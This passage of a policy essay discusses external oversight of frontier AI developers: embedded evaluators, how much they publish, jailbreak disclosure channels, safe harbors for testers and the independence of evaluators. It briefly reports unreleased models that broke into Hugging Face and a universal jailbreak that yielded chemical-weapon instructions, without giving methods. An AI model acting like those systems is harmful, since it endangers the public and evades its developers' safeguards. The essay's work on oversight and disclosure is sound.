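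Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but concluded that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the projects as part of its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies had signed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

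Transluce's restriction on internal models matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

### How much should evaluators publish?

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what evaluators could publish: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the supporting evidence. The developer gives up the least if nothing is published, but then nobody outside can judge the review or press the company to fix anything. A bare statement may mislead people who take the review as proof that the company's safeguards work. A summary tells readers what the evaluators concluded but doesn't let them check the evidence.

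Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for narrow redactions, while the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. An agreement could also let the developer withdraw before publication, which might persuade more companies to take part. But a company that disliked the findings could then reduce the report to a statement that a review had happened.

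These choices affect how much a company loses by inviting evaluators in. An embedded evaluator that publishes everything can harm a developer as much as a public reporting duty would, but the developer can avoid that harm by not inviting the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn of this chilling effect, since companies that host voluntary assessments take on legal and reputational risks that companies refusing them avoid. Developers that arrange reviews one at a time may also schedule them when they expect good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They suggest periodic reviews until there are enough evaluators for that.

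### When an outsider may find the flaw first

A developer has less reason to avoid searching if an outsider may find the flaw first. In the worked example, a 50% chance of that doubled the reporting cost the developer would accept, to $1.75m, and a 75% chance would raise it to $3.5m.

Developers have considerable influence over that chance, because they decide who may test their products and what happens to the results. Some run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but testers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms require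 testers to get its consent before revealing any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

Testers outside these programs have other problems. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a tester who reports success may be admitting a violation. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, at the address it gave for such reports, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

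Even a company that accepts a report usually grades its severity by rules that outsiders can't see, so it can easily reclassify the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Published statistics would show how often executives overruled the expert.

The two have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Their best evidence that the obstacles are a choice comes from Anthropic. After the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak, the company opened a channel for hacking jailbreaks that requires no non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay the testers, but they can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the channel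 for weapons-related jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to ignore reports of safeguard weaknesses. A reporting duty that began with discovery might make this worse, since a company could avoid the duty by not reading the reports it receives. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating a company as having discovered a flaw a few days after a credible report arrives, whether or not anyone has opened the report.

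A third party could also take over receiving the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them consistently, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. The finder could publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but responding is still voluntary for developers.

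Testers would also need legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators. These would stop a company from suing or banning people who test its models in good faith. Unlike safe harbors for self-reporting companies, they protect the outsider who finds a flaw, which makes it riskier for the company not to look for flaws itself.

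Government testers can examine some systems that independent testers can't. The AI Security Institute relies on companies to let it test models before release, but the GAO didn't need their permission to secretly test public chatbots. A developer therefore can't count on hiding a jailbreak by refusing to cooperate, though it could still hide a broken internal monitor.

### Small developers, thin audits and friendly evaluators

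A duty to test would be a heavy burden for small companies. A $1m test is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500m a year and 10% for one that earns $10m. Illinois avoids the problem by requiring audits only of large developers, but a small company can also release a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to fit a policy's purpose and updating them as the technology changes. For safeguards, this suggests basing the duty on what a model can do, perhaps with a short first test that triggers a longer one only if the model shows dangerous abilities. Under the EU Code, smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. Standard contracts and shared test methods, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded assessments, would lower the cost further.

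Large companies could afford the tests but might treat them as a formality. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Scale is a problem even when the company means well. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That seems right for an audit of the whole company, but a small team can still do useful work if it chooses its own targets, as METR's three-week visit suggests.

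The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

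Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access and will negotiate the larger assessment planned for 2027. An evaluator that wants to work with a company again has a reason to be tactful. Openness about the process helps readers notice when an evaluator has been too tactful. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions and explained the differences.

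A law could go further by having the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for the NRC, so a plant can't replace them with friendlier ones. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Such rules would be hard to apply strictly while so few organizations can do the work, and METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI.
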